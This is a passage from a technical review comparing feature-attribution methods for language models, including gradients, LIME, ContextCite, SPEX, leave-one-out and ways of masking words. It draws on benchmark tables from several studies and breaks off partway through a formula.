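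The resulting classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts that contained a shortcut, while classifiers without this training were right only half the time. So the trained classifiers must have been using the planted words, and nothing else in the texts could have revealed the labels.

Bastings and colleagues then measured what share of the planted words appeared at the top of each ranking, counting the first word for a one-word shortcut and the first two for a pair. The table gives the range across three datasets: short sentences from film reviews, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments.

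| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, two words | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 99% | 87–100% | 37–100% | 50–56% |
| Gradient times input | 29–59% | 31–58% | 100% | 35–92% |
| Integrated gradients | 69–99% | 47–71% | 100% | 71–87% |
| LIME, 3,000 masks | 98–100% | 59–88% | 100% | 66–85% |

(Integrated gradients uses logits, with the mask token as the baseline for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM. LIME replaces removed words with the unknown-word token.)

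The plain gradient was nearly perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it typically found only one word of each two-word shortcut. Gradient times input was good on the LSTM and poor on BERT, so anyone who had tested only one model would have recommended the wrong method for the other. LIME was never the best on BERT's two-word shortcuts, but it was reasonably good everywhere.

The results of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. When BERT had learned one-word shortcuts from film-review sentences, a zero baseline found 29% of the planted words, the mask token 71% and the padding token 79%. In full reviews, the same baselines found 59%, 99% and 28%. The padding token was the best baseline on one dataset and the worst on the other, even though the model and the type of shortcut were the same.

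Bastings and colleagues also found that switching from logits to probabilities changed the results for integrated gradients but made little difference to the simpler gradient methods. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit times $p(1-p)$. For a given text, this factor is the same for every word, so the simpler methods rank the words in the same order either way. Integrated gradients averages gradients over many points, and the factor is different at each of them, so the ranking can change.

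Both studies found the plain gradient weak on LSTMs, but only the later one tested BERT, which may be why they seem to disagree. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) also found that the length of the gradient beat gradient times input in all but two cases. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT has less noisy gradients because it has residual connections, which carry signals past each layer unchanged. The choice of test may also matter, because a text with one planted shortcut contains little strong evidence against the label, so a score without a sign loses less there than on a hybrid document.

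Bastings and colleagues ran each test on a single trained model and didn't include leave-one-out. Leave-one-out would probably have done well, because each two-word shortcut needs both its words, so removing either one breaks it. They also didn't plant the same shortcut twice in a text, which would have been the hardest case for leave-one-out, and for gradients too if the output had levelled off.

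### Comparisons on current language models

BERT and LSTMs are far smaller than the models people use now. The more recent comparisons are harder to learn from because most appear in papers that promote a new method, with gradients as one of the baselines it is meant to outperform.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tested gradient methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, alongside their own method, LTP. They zeroed the embeddings of the top-scoring tokens and recorded the probability of the correct next token, then did the same with every token except the top-scoring ones. The second result minus the first, taken over a range of cut-offs, gives a total in which higher is better:

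| Method | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| LTP (their own) | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Integrated gradients was clearly better than random on all three tasks, but the plain gradient, which had found shortcuts in BERT so well, was close to random or worse. The difference may come from the model, or from the test, since Jantsch and colleagues planted no answers and judged the scores by removal. They didn't run leave-one-out or LIME, so the table can't show whether removal would have done better than gradients. Cohen-Wang and colleagues included a gradient baseline in their tests of ContextCite and also judged it by removal.

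Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, compared gradient and removal methods on a test where the words that should matter are largely known in advance. They joined part of a story to a science passage, added a question about the science, and measured how much of the attribution fell on the relevant words of the passage rather than on the story. On four models (GPT-J, LLaMA, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5), integrated gradients scored between −0.41 and −0.28, and ContextCite scored between −0.18 and −0.09. HETA, their own method, scored between 4.25 and 5.10.

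In the published results, removal beat gradients on every model, but this is weak evidence for removal until someone explains the scale of the numbers. Pramanik and colleagues say that they scaled the scores for each text to add up to 1, and they define HETA's scores as never negative. Under those rules no result for HETA can be higher than 1, so the published numbers must come from some other calculation. It's also odd that both established methods gave more weight to an irrelevant story than to the words that contained the answer.

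Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, report that their own method far outperformed integrated gradients and SHAP on versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B that they had fine-tuned to classify text. The SHAP variant they used was GradientSHAP, which relies on gradients, rather than a removal method like KernelSHAP. For the correct answers, they used GPT-4.1's rankings of the words in each text by importance, and two human annotators broadly agreed with those rankings. The comparison therefore tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

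In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026), who had no method to promote, preferred integrated gradients to a version of KernelSHAP, mainly because integrated gradients gave more stable scores. Kancharla compared the methods on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, by inspecting examples rather than running a numerical test. Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline involves no random sampling, which gives it an advantage on stability whether or not it is faithful.

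## How much interactions matter in real text

A method that gives each word a single score can't capture how the words in a phrase like "not bad" interact, but ordinary text may not contain many such phrases. Researchers have tested single removals and additive scores on real reviews, articles and reasoning, with mixed results.

### An early comparison on ChatGPT

In October 2023, Huang and colleagues compared occlusion with LIME on 100 sentences from film reviews. ChatGPT labelled each sentence as positive or negative and wrote a confidence between 0 and 1. Under one prompt, it scored every word before classifying the sentence; the other prompt reversed this order.

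| | Occlusion, words first | LIME, words first | Occlusion, verdict first | LIME, verdict first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Labels flipped by removing the top word | 18% | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Share of words removed before the label flips | 57% | 50% | 64% | 56% |

LIME did better on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and it flipped the label with fewer removals. Occlusion did better only at removing a single word, where it has a built-in advantage. In another test, which removed about a fifth of the words at once, removing the words LIME chose flipped 40% and 31% of the labels, compared with 29% and 17% for occlusion.

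Interactions would produce this pattern, but so would rounding. ChatGPT tended to type round values such as 0.8 and 0.9, and removing a word often left the value unchanged, so occlusion scored 82.6% of words zero under the words-first prompt and 54.5% under the verdict-first prompt. The sentences averaged 18 words, so only about three words per sentence had a nonzero score under the words-first prompt. Huang and colleagues broke ties at random, so when a test removed more than three words, some of them were chosen at random.

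Rounding affects LIME less than occlusion. Suppose a word adds 0.03 to a model's confidence, and the model rounds its confidence to the nearest 0.1. Removing the word from a sentence at 0.90 gives 0.87, which rounds back to 0.9, so occlusion gives the word a score of zero. But in some of LIME's masks, removing the word would move the confidence across a rounding boundary. Averaged over many masks, the resulting change is roughly 0.03. LIME could therefore beat occlusion even if the words' effects added up without interactions.

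Redundancy in the text also causes zeros, and these reflect the model's real behavior rather than rounding. ChatGPT could often guess the missing words from the rest of the sentence. It gave a confidence of 0.9 to "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever". The confidence was still 0.8 after "greatest", "family-oriented", "fantasy-adventure" and "ever" were removed. It fell to 0.5 only when "One" was removed too, presumably because "One of the ... movies" suggests a word like "best".

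Comparing the two prompts gives some idea of how much the typed numbers matter. The share of zeros differed by 28 points, although the sentences were the same and the missing words were presumably just as easy to guess. The way ChatGPT produced its confidence probably explains most of that gap, but the experiment can't separate the causes any further. Reading the label's probability from the model, instead of using a typed number, would remove the rounding, but the model could still guess the missing words. The sample is also small, so the difference between 18% and 13% is only five sentences.

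### ContextCite's additive scores

The best evidence that additive scores can be good enough comes from ContextCite, which fits a weighted sum to the effects of random removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on answers that two open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, wrote from Wikipedia articles, sets of short documents and news stories. They used up to 1,000 examples of each and treated each sentence of the context as a feature. For every statement in an answer, they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the statement's log-probability fell.

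With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and baselines based on attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning. The Wikipedia articles averaged 166 sentences, so leave-one-out needed about five times as many model calls on them. ContextCite also got high linear datamodeling scores, meaning it ranked random masks in roughly the right order. Results were similar on Mistral-7B and, in a smaller test, on the much larger Llama-3-70B.

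When Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer questions again using only the highest-scoring sources, its answers improved on both sets of questions they tried. One set was HotpotQA, where interactions ought to cause problems because each question requires facts from more than one document, and one fact may be useless without the other.

But some sentences must have interacted wherever ContextCite removed three or five sentences and beat leave-one-out. If sentences acted separately, leave-one-out would measure each one's contribution exactly. Its three highest-scoring sentences would then be the best three to remove, and no method could beat it at any cut-off. This holds whether the effects add up in logits or in log-probabilities, because leave-one-out ranks the sentences the same way on both scales.

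On DROP, whose questions require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, ContextCite predicted the effects of random masks less well with words as features than with sentences, though it still matched or beat the baselines. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that an answer may depend on many words, in which case LASSO needs more masks, or that words may depend on each other more than sentences do, in which case no weighted sum will fit well even with more masks.

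### SPEX and the limits of an additive fit

Kang and colleagues tested how well a weighted sum can fit when masks are plentiful. They gave SPEX and the additive methods the same number of masks and compared their $R^2$ on new random masks. The texts were 160 film reviews, 100 DROP questions and 100 HotpotQA questions. A fine-tuned DistilBERT classified the reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, answered the questions. They used between 16,000 and 43,000 masks per text, depending on its length.

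| Text | Number of features | Additive fit | Fit with pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 0.62 | not run | 0.76 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | not run | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 0.43 | not run | 0.67 |
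| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | not run | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | not run | 0.63 |

(The additive fit is a regression with equal weights. LIME came within 0.02 of it in every row.)

A shortage of masks can't explain the low additive scores, because even the longest reviews had about 20 masks for every coefficient. What remains is interaction. In terms of the parity terms $F(T)$ that SPEX estimates, the highest $R^2$ that any additive surrogate can reach over all masks is

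$$R^2_{\text{additive}} = \frac{\sum_i F(\{i\})^2}{\sum_{T \neq \varnothing} F(T)^2},$$

the share of the variation that comes from single features. For "not bad" this gives 0.35, the same as the fit to its four masks. By this measure, interactions accounted for about 16% of the variation in the shortest reviews, 41% in the longest, 62% in the shortest HotpotQA contexts and 71% in the shortest DROP paragraphs.

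In the reviews short enough to test, interactions between pairs of words accounted for most of what the single-word fit missed. Adding pairs raised $R^2$ from 0.68 to 0.90 for reviews of 32 to 63 words. The shortest HotpotQA contexts needed larger groups, with $R^2$ rising from 0.63 with pairs to 0.77 with triples and 0.84 with groups of four.

Kang and colleagues summarise the advantage of SPEX over additive methods as up to 20%. In their full results for texts with at least 64 features, the difference in $R^2$ ranges from 0.04 to 0.24, so the gain depends heavily on the text. On the longest DROP paragraphs, SPEX had an $R^2$ of 0.55, so the single words and the few large interactions it found together explained little more than half of the variation.

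KernelSHAP did far worse than the other additive methods. Its $R^2$ was below zero for most of the longer texts and about −17 for the longest reviews. Kang and colleagues find this unsurprising because Shapley values aren't designed to predict the outputs for random masks. Sampling error may also have contributed, since KernelSHAP had to score up to two thousand words in a single text.

Kang and colleagues also describe a case in which single-word scores could have misled someone trying to correct an error. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered their modified trolley problem correctly only 11.8% of the time. The correct answer is not to pull the lever, and the last sentence of the problem is a warning that pulling it may cause physical strain, which is another reason not to. The Shapley values were strongly negative for words such as "pulling" and "lever" but positive for the words around them.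 SPEX gave negative scores to many words in that sentence, and deleting the whole sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This is only one prompt, though, and they don't report the sum of the Shapley values over the sentence, which might also have been negative.

### ProxySPEX and the plateau

Butler and colleagues made a similar comparison with fewer masks. They used 20 long reviews, 50 HotpotQA questions, 50 DROP questions and 50 captioned images. For the questions, they name two Llama models with 8 billion weights in the main text but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in the appendix, so it isn't clear which model produced the results.

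As the number of masks grew, the LASSO fit levelled off while ProxySPEX kept improving. On average, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15–25% better, depending on the number of masks. The plateau helps to decide between the two explanations that Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave for their weaker results on words, because LASSO would have kept improving if it had only needed more masks.

Butler and colleagues then used each method to choose a set of features whose removal should change the output most. Removing the ProxySPEX sets changed the output over 20% more than removing the LASSO sets. This is a more practical result than a higher $R^2$, because someone who relied on the additive scores would have picked a less influential set of words or sentences.

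However, interaction methods are worth using only with enough data. When Butler and colleagues gave SPEX the same masks for this removal test, it beat LASSO only on the film reviews. Even at their smallest setting for HotpotQA, they used at least 768 masks per question, 24 times as many as the 32 that ContextCite can work with. Their results therefore don't show that modelling interactions would help someone who can make only a few dozen model calls.

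### Task, feature size or measure

Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly scored sentences and Kang and colleagues mostly scored words, but results on HotpotQA suggest that this difference doesn't explain their disagreement. Both teams used sentences as features on that dataset. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that an additive surrogate worked well, while the additive fits of Kang and colleagues explained only 38–53% of the variation.

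The choice of measure probably explains much of the difference. For a least-squares fit, an $R^2$ of 0.53 means a correlation of about 0.73 between the predicted and actual outputs. The linear datamodeling score is also a correlation, though of ranks, so a surrogate with a mediocre $R^2$ can still score well on it. Removing the top few sentences is an even easier test, because a method only has to find those sentences and can be wrong about all the others.

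The two teams also used different scales. ContextCite fits logits, which have no upper limit, whereas Kang and colleagues used the average log-probability per token, which levels off at zero as the response becomes certain. For example, a one-token answer might have a logit of −4 without either of two sentences, 0 with either one alone and 4 with both. The effects add up exactly in logits, so an additive fit has an $R^2$ of 1, but the same four outputs give an $R^2$ of 0.82 on the log-probability scale. Some of the interaction that Kang and colleagues measured could come from this levelling off.

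The two groups also used different models and different ways of removing text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences, while Kang and colleagues replaced them with a placeholder, which a model may treat as a sign that something is missing.

The task seems to matter too. Additive fits did better on the words of film reviews, with an $R^2$ of 0.59 to 0.84, than on the sentences of HotpotQA. This makes sense if many words in a review each shift the verdict a little, whereas a HotpotQA answer may need two facts together. But Kang and colleagues changed the model and the value function along with the task, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difference is due to the task. Feature size could still matter within a single task, and testing that would require splitting the same prompts into words and then into sentences.

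### Documents that state a fact more than once

The simplest case in which single removals fail is a document that repeats a fact, and such documents are common. In October 2026, Yuan and colleagues checked two benchmarks of questions about long documents that contain charts and tables. In MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5% of questions depended on a fact that also appeared outside the annotated evidence. MMDocRAG supplies retrieved passages and images with each question. In 28% of its questions, one of these items outside the annotated evidence was enough on its own to establish a required fact.

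The true rates are probably higher, because Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the annotation and two human reviewers found copies it had missed. Correcting for this raises both rates to about a third, although the correction rests on only 15 questions per benchmark. The rate also varies with the type of document. More than half of the questions about financial reports had a copy, compared with 4% of those about tutorial slides. The copy was often a sentence that restated a value from a chart.

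Yuan and colleagues then tested four models on questions for which a copy was present. When they covered the annotated evidence, 76–94% of the correct answers stayed correct. That fell to 20–53% when they also covered every known copy. For facts with no known copy, only 11–33% of correct answers stayed correct after they covered the annotated evidence, so the models weren't simply ignoring the documents.

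By a rough calculation, removing one passage would wrongly suggest to a user that the answer didn't depend on the document in about 8–18% of cases. This assumes that the 41–56% of correct answers that survived the first test but not the second are typical of every question with a copy. The range could easily be wrong, because there were only 25 to 32 answers per model and the researchers selected the facts instead of sampling them at random.

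They also ran ContextCite on the same inputs, using 128 masks and Qwen3-4B, a small open model. When a fact had copies, the annotated passage got about a third of the score it would otherwise have had, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13. All the copies together scored about as much as a single passage normally does. The regression therefore preserved the credit that leave-one-out loses, but spread it so thinly that a user who looked only at the top few passages could miss the annotated one. The rankings were only moderately stable between 64 and 128 masks.

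Redundancy can also distort benchmarks for testing attribution. DocAttriBench finds the correct evidence for each question by masking parts of a page and keeping the part whose removal matters most, and it filters out ambiguous cases. Yuan and colleagues matched it to their own annotations and found that it kept 68% of the questions whose evidence had no copies but only 37% of those whose evidence did. They can't prove that the filter caused the difference, but a benchmark with few repeated facts will make single removals look more reliable than they are.

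### Reasoning traces

Many current models write out a long series of steps before answering, and these reasoning traces seem to contain even more dispensable text than documents do. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied 1,880 correct solutions to mathematics problems by four models: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and a 7-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They cut each solution off after its first step, then after its second, and so on, each time forcing the model to answer immediately.

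On average, the models did not need the last 61–93% of their steps, depending on the model and problem set. In six of the eight combinations, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the solutions. Harder problems needed more steps, but even on the hardest competition problems, 46–85% of the steps were unnecessary.

Zhai and colleagues also describe a leave-one-out test for traces, in which a step is critical only if deleting it alone makes the answer wrong. If a model can lose most of its later steps at once, deleting just one will seldom matter, so leave-one-out should give most steps a score of zero. Some of those steps would score zero because another step duplicates their information. For example, a step that checks an earlier calculation repeats its result, so the model can lose either step and still have the result from the other.

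But a step can also be dispensable because the model didn't need any written reasoning. The measure starts from the first step, so a problem that the model could solve with no steps gets the same value as one whose first step contains the solution. A second experiment suggests that this matters. Zhai and colleagues gave the same shortened traces to GPT-4o mini, which had to supply the answer, and the share of steps that could be removed fell to between 31% and 60%. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking on competition problems, it fell from 91% to 31%.

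Zhai and colleagues attribute that gap to Qwen3's familiarity with its own style of reasoning. Another possibility is that Qwen3 could work out much of the solution without writing it down, while GPT-4o mini could not. Deleting the whole trace would help distinguish these explanations. If the model still answers correctly, it didn't need the steps. If it then fails, even though deleting any single step does no harm, the steps can substitute for each other.

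### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares surrogates with and without interaction terms on a current model. Kang and colleagues came closest, but they used DistilBERT and a model with 3 billion weights. A better comparison would use the same prompts and masks for every surrogate, and would split each prompt once into words and once into sentences. By saving the log-probability of every token, researchers could compute both logits and log-probabilities from the same runs and see how much of the interaction depends on the scale. They could also delete the features in one set of runs and replace them with a placeholder in another to see how much depends on the removal method.

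For short prompts, they wouldn't need to fit anything. A context of 12 sentences has 4,096 masks, few enough to run them all. The parity terms would then be exact, and the share of the variation that comes from groups of $d$ sentences would be

$$\frac{\sum_{|T|=d} F(T)^2}{\sum_{T \neq \varnothing} F(T)^2}.$$

This would show how much single sentences, pairs and larger groups contribute, without assuming that only a few interactions are large. Including some prompts that state the key fact twice would show how much of the interaction comes from repetition.

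Longer prompts would still require surrogates, and the number of masks matters as much as the fit for these prompts. Researchers should compare the surrogates at 32 masks, several hundred and tens of thousands, measuring both $R^2$ on new masks and the effect of removing the features that each surrogate ranks highest. If interaction terms raise $R^2$ but lead to the same choice of features, most users can ignore them. If they change the choice even at a few hundred masks, additive scores are missing interactions that users have enough compute to find.

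## Whether text with missing words is a fair test

Leave-one-out, LIME and SPEX all run the model on text with words missing. Such text may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. If the output changes partly because the text is malformed and partly because the words' information is gone, the scores mix the two effects.

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a sentiment classifier that labels every ungrammatical sentence negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" positive. Removing "masterpiece" leaves "It's a", which the classifier labels negative, so "masterpiece" gets a high score. But removing "a" also makes the sentence ungrammatical, so "a" would score just as highly. In a negative review, removing a word would never change the label, so even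 the harshest word would score about zero.

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token (a filler symbol) lowered this to 0.890, while replacing it with the word "a" lowered it only to 0.977. Most of the comma's apparent importance therefore came from the padding token.

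If the damage from a missing word lowers the logit by the same amount whichever word it is, leave-one-out and an additive regression both add that amount to every word's score, and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when the damage depends on the word. Dropping "a" is more likely to break a sentence's grammar than dropping "very", so "a" would score too high if the classifier is sensitive to grammar. Kim and colleagues did find that padding tokens produced high scores for punctuation and for words like "to".

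Even if a model reacts the same way whichever words are removed, its reaction can distort the size and sign of the scores. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical image classifier that was biased towards predicting "healthy" when parts of a scan were covered, even with the tumour still in view. The paper proposes correcting this by recalibrating the classifier's output probabilities.

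Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the usual form of this objection fails. If a trained model's confidence falls when a word is removed, the removal clearly caused the fall. A model trained on text with missing words might have responded differently, but it would be a different model from the one being explained.

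Their own objection is that people expect scores to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar input the output depends more on accidents such as the random initial weights. They imagine a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary, with a mask token replacing removed words. Removing any word leaves only a mask token, which the classifier never saw in that training. A word with a 0.95 probability of being positive then scores 0.05 if the classifier happens to give the mask token 0.9, but 0.75 if it happens to give 0.2.

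The risk grows with the number of missing words. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, measured how many percentage points of accuracy BERT classifiers lost on three datasets:

| Change to the text | Film reviews (SST) | Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | Questions about passages (MultiRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One word replaced with BERT's suggestions | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
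| LIME's masks, about half the words deleted | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Some of this loss occurs because the missing words carried information. The loss from deleting one word was at most 1.3 points larger than the loss from replacing it, so broken grammar can't matter much for leave-one-out on these tasks, though it could matter a lot for LIME. It should matter less when the features are whole sentences, because deleting a sentence leaves the others grammatical.

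### Ways of removing a word

There are five common ways to take a word out, and each leaves the model with something different:

| Method | What is left | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter text | Neighbouring words join up and later words shift position |
| Zero vector | The same text with zeros for the word's embedding | No real word has that embedding |
| Mask or unknown token | The same text with a marker in the gap | The marker means little to a model that never trained with it |
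| Blocked attention | The same text, but the other words can't draw on the removed one | The user has to change the model's internal settings |
| Filling in | A complete text with another word in the gap | The new word brings its own meaning |

Blocking attention works on transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models. Transformers use attention to add information from other words to each word's internal representation. Setting the removed word's entry in the attention mask to zero cuts it off from the rest of the text without changing any word's position.

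Hase and colleagues compared all five methods on BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. They trained ten copies of each model on film reviews and ten on sentence pairs, and measured accuracy with a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words removed. They assumed that the least disruptive method would preserve accuracy best. Blocked attention and the mask token did best. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower with zero vectors than with the mask token, and RoBERTa's was up to 4.7 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention.

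Filling in was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it is the only one that aims to produce normal text. Accuracy is probably a poor way to judge it, because the language model can add evidence for the wrong label, which a blank does not. For example, it might fill the gap in "a ___ film" with "dull" when the review is positive. The result is better evidence about the four methods that leave a gap.

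Kim and colleagues avoided the mask token because it never appears when a classifier is trained on its task. But it appears constantly in BERT's pretraining, which consists largely of predicting masked words. The results of Hase and colleagues suggest that the effects of this pretraining persist after BERT is fine-tuned for a particular task.

That advantage doesn't apply to models such as Llama, which learned by predicting the next word and never trained with a mask token. Typing "[MASK]" into their prompt just adds a strange string. Deletion and blocked attention don't need a special token, so they seem the better choices for these models, but Hase and colleagues didn't include any such models in their comparison.

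There is a little evidence on blocking attention to words. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested AtMan, which changes the attention to a token and measures the effect on the output. They used Llama 3.1-8B and 350 questions, and checked how highly each method ranked the words in the passage that make up the answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, AtMan scored 0.32, compared with 0.11 for random scores, 0.57 for a gradient-based method called AttnLRP and 0.60 for their own method. They didn't test deletion, so the result doesn't show whether blocking attention to a word works better than deleting it.

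*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) favours rewriting the text with another language model so that it still reads normally. Different rewriting models led to similar conclusions about which attribution methods were best, but simpler ways of replacing tokens did not. According to the paper, natural text is especially important for instruction-tuned models that haven't been fine-tuned on the task. The agreement between rewriting models is reassuring, but they may tend to alter text in similar ways.

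### Models that stay confident on fragments

The examples so far involve a model that overreacts to missing words, but Feng and colleagues found that a model can also underreact. They repeatedly removed the least important remaining word from a question for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", which the model had to answer from a paragraph about Tesla. The procedure reduced the question to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

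This was typical. Questions about paragraphs and questions about images both shrank to 2.3 words on average, and 1.5 words remained on a third task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Unlike the models, people did much worse with the shortened versions. Their score fell from 81 to 32 on the paragraph questions and from 76% to 41% on the image questions. Feng and colleagues also showed people a reduced text beside one with randomly chosen words removed, and people preferred each about equally often.

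In another question, "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the procedure removed "Broncos" first. The paragraph mentioned two teams, so the question no longer had a clear answer, but the model's confidence hardly changed. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a fault in the model rather than in the explanation. A low score for "Broncos" is accurate, and it shows that the model wasn't properly using the question.

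The fragments are worst cases, because the procedure searches for removals that have little effect on the model's output. The paragraph or image also stayed intact, so the model could pick a likely answer with little of the question left. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about sufficiency. A few words score well on it if they keep the model confident on their own, so "did" would get an excellent score.

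Researchers have proposed two ways to train models to handle fragments better. Feng and colleagues trained their models further to be as uncertain as possible on the reduced texts. Accuracy on normal examples barely changed, and the paragraph questions shrank to 5.0 words on average instead of 2.3. The gains on the other two tasks were smaller, from 1.5 to 2.2 words and from 2.3 to 2.9.

Hase and colleagues instead add a damaged copy of every training example, which keeps the original label but only 5% to 50% of the words. The classifier can't recover the label from words that don't indicate it, so it should learn how likely each label is given the remaining words, which is arguably what a removal method needs. Accuracy on normal text fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on damaged text rose by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice between deletion,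 mask tokens, zero vectors and blocked attention made almost no difference.

Explanations scored worse for models trained on damaged text than for ordinary models. Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words and kept the set that scored best. On sentence pairs, the best set's sufficiency, where lower is better, was −1.5 points for ordinary models and 15.4 for models trained on damaged text. The negative score means that a few words made the model slightly more confident than the full text did. On a set of yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness, where higher is better, fell from 55.8 to 31.6. Much of what looked like good explanation of the ordinary models therefore came from the search finding fragments for which they produced strange outputs.

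Either kind of training produces a new model, so it can help a developer who plans from the start to explain a classifier, but it can't help explain an answer that an existing chatbot has already given.

### Filling the gap with a language model

In 2020 two groups independently proposed leaving the model alone and repairing the text. Harbecke and Alt called their method OLM, and Kim and colleagues called theirs Input Marginalization. Both ask BERT which words could fill the gap, run the classifier with those words, and average the results:

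$$f(x_{-i}) \approx \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w).$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$, $p(w \mid x_{-i})$ is BERT's probability for $w$ in the gap, and $f(x_{-i}, w)$ is the classifier's output with $w$ in the gap. The score is the output on the original text minus the average of $f(x_{-i}, w)$ over $w$, weighted by $p(w \mid x_{-i})$. OLM compares probabilities and estimates the average from 100 random draws per word. Input Marginalization compares log-odds and leaves out words with very low probability under BERT.

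Deletion tests whether the model makes the same prediction without a word, whereas OLM compares the word with others that might have stood in its place. For example, RoBERTa correctly classified the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. Deleting "forced" makes little difference, because the remaining words are negative enough. But BERT's suggestions for the gap include "warm" and "beautiful", and either one switches RoBERTa's prediction to positive, so OLM gives "forced" a high score.

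Harbecke and Alt found only a moderate correlation between OLM's scores and those from deletion: 0.60 on sentence pairs, 0.52 on film reviews and 0.25 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low correlation for grammar makes sense because deleting a word can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. These results show that the two methods differ, but not which is more faithful.

Kim and colleagues did report an advantage for Input Marginalization. When they replaced the top-scoring words with BERT's suggestions, up to a fifth of the text, the classifier's probability fell faster with Input Marginalization's scores than with those from leave-one-out using padding or unknown tokens. Input Marginalization also gave words that human annotators had marked as neutral an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 for leave-one-out with padding tokens.

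Pham and colleagues reproduced the first result, then added leave-one-out with plain deletion and a second version of the test that deletes words instead of replacing them. The figures are for film reviews, and lower is better:

| Method being tested | Test replaces words using BERT | Test deletes words |
|---|---|---|
| Input Marginalization | 0.492 | 0.473 |
| Leave-one-out, padding token | 0.497 | 0.437 |
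| Leave-one-out, unknown token | 0.505 | 0.446 |
| Leave-one-out, deletion | 0.507 | 0.424 |

The ranking nearly reverses between the two tests. Each test gives better scores to the method that removes words in the same way, so neither can show which method is better. On sentence pairs, too, Input Marginalization was best on the test that used BERT and worst on the test that deleted words.

Pham and colleagues also tried four measures that don't have this bias, for a total of six across three datasets, and found no evidence that Input Marginalization was better than leave-one-out. For two of the four, they deleted or replaced the top-scoring words in every training and test example and trained new classifiers on the result. With 10% of the words deleted, accuracy fell to 74.6% for leave-one-out and 76.2% for Input Marginalization, compared with 89.2% for random words. That was the only significant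 difference between the two methods, and it favoured leave-one-out.

Retraining makes the damaged text familiar to the classifier, but it measures which words are useful for the task rather than which words the original classifier used. Leave-one-out also scored best overall on the third measure, agreement with words that people had highlighted, though this tests whether an explanation is plausible to people, not whether it is faithful to the classifier.

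In the fourth, which is more telling, Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's last layer with random weights, which should change any explanation of it. On film reviews, leave-one-out scores changed sign 71% of the time, and Input Marginalization scores did so 62% of the time. In a sentence about hot air balloons, "hot", "air" and "balloons" scored near zero under Input Marginalization with both the trained classifier and three randomised ones.

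The formula explains why. If BERT gives the original word a probability of $q$, the difference in probability is

$$f(x) - f(x_{-i}) = (1-q)\,\big(f(x) - \bar f\big),$$

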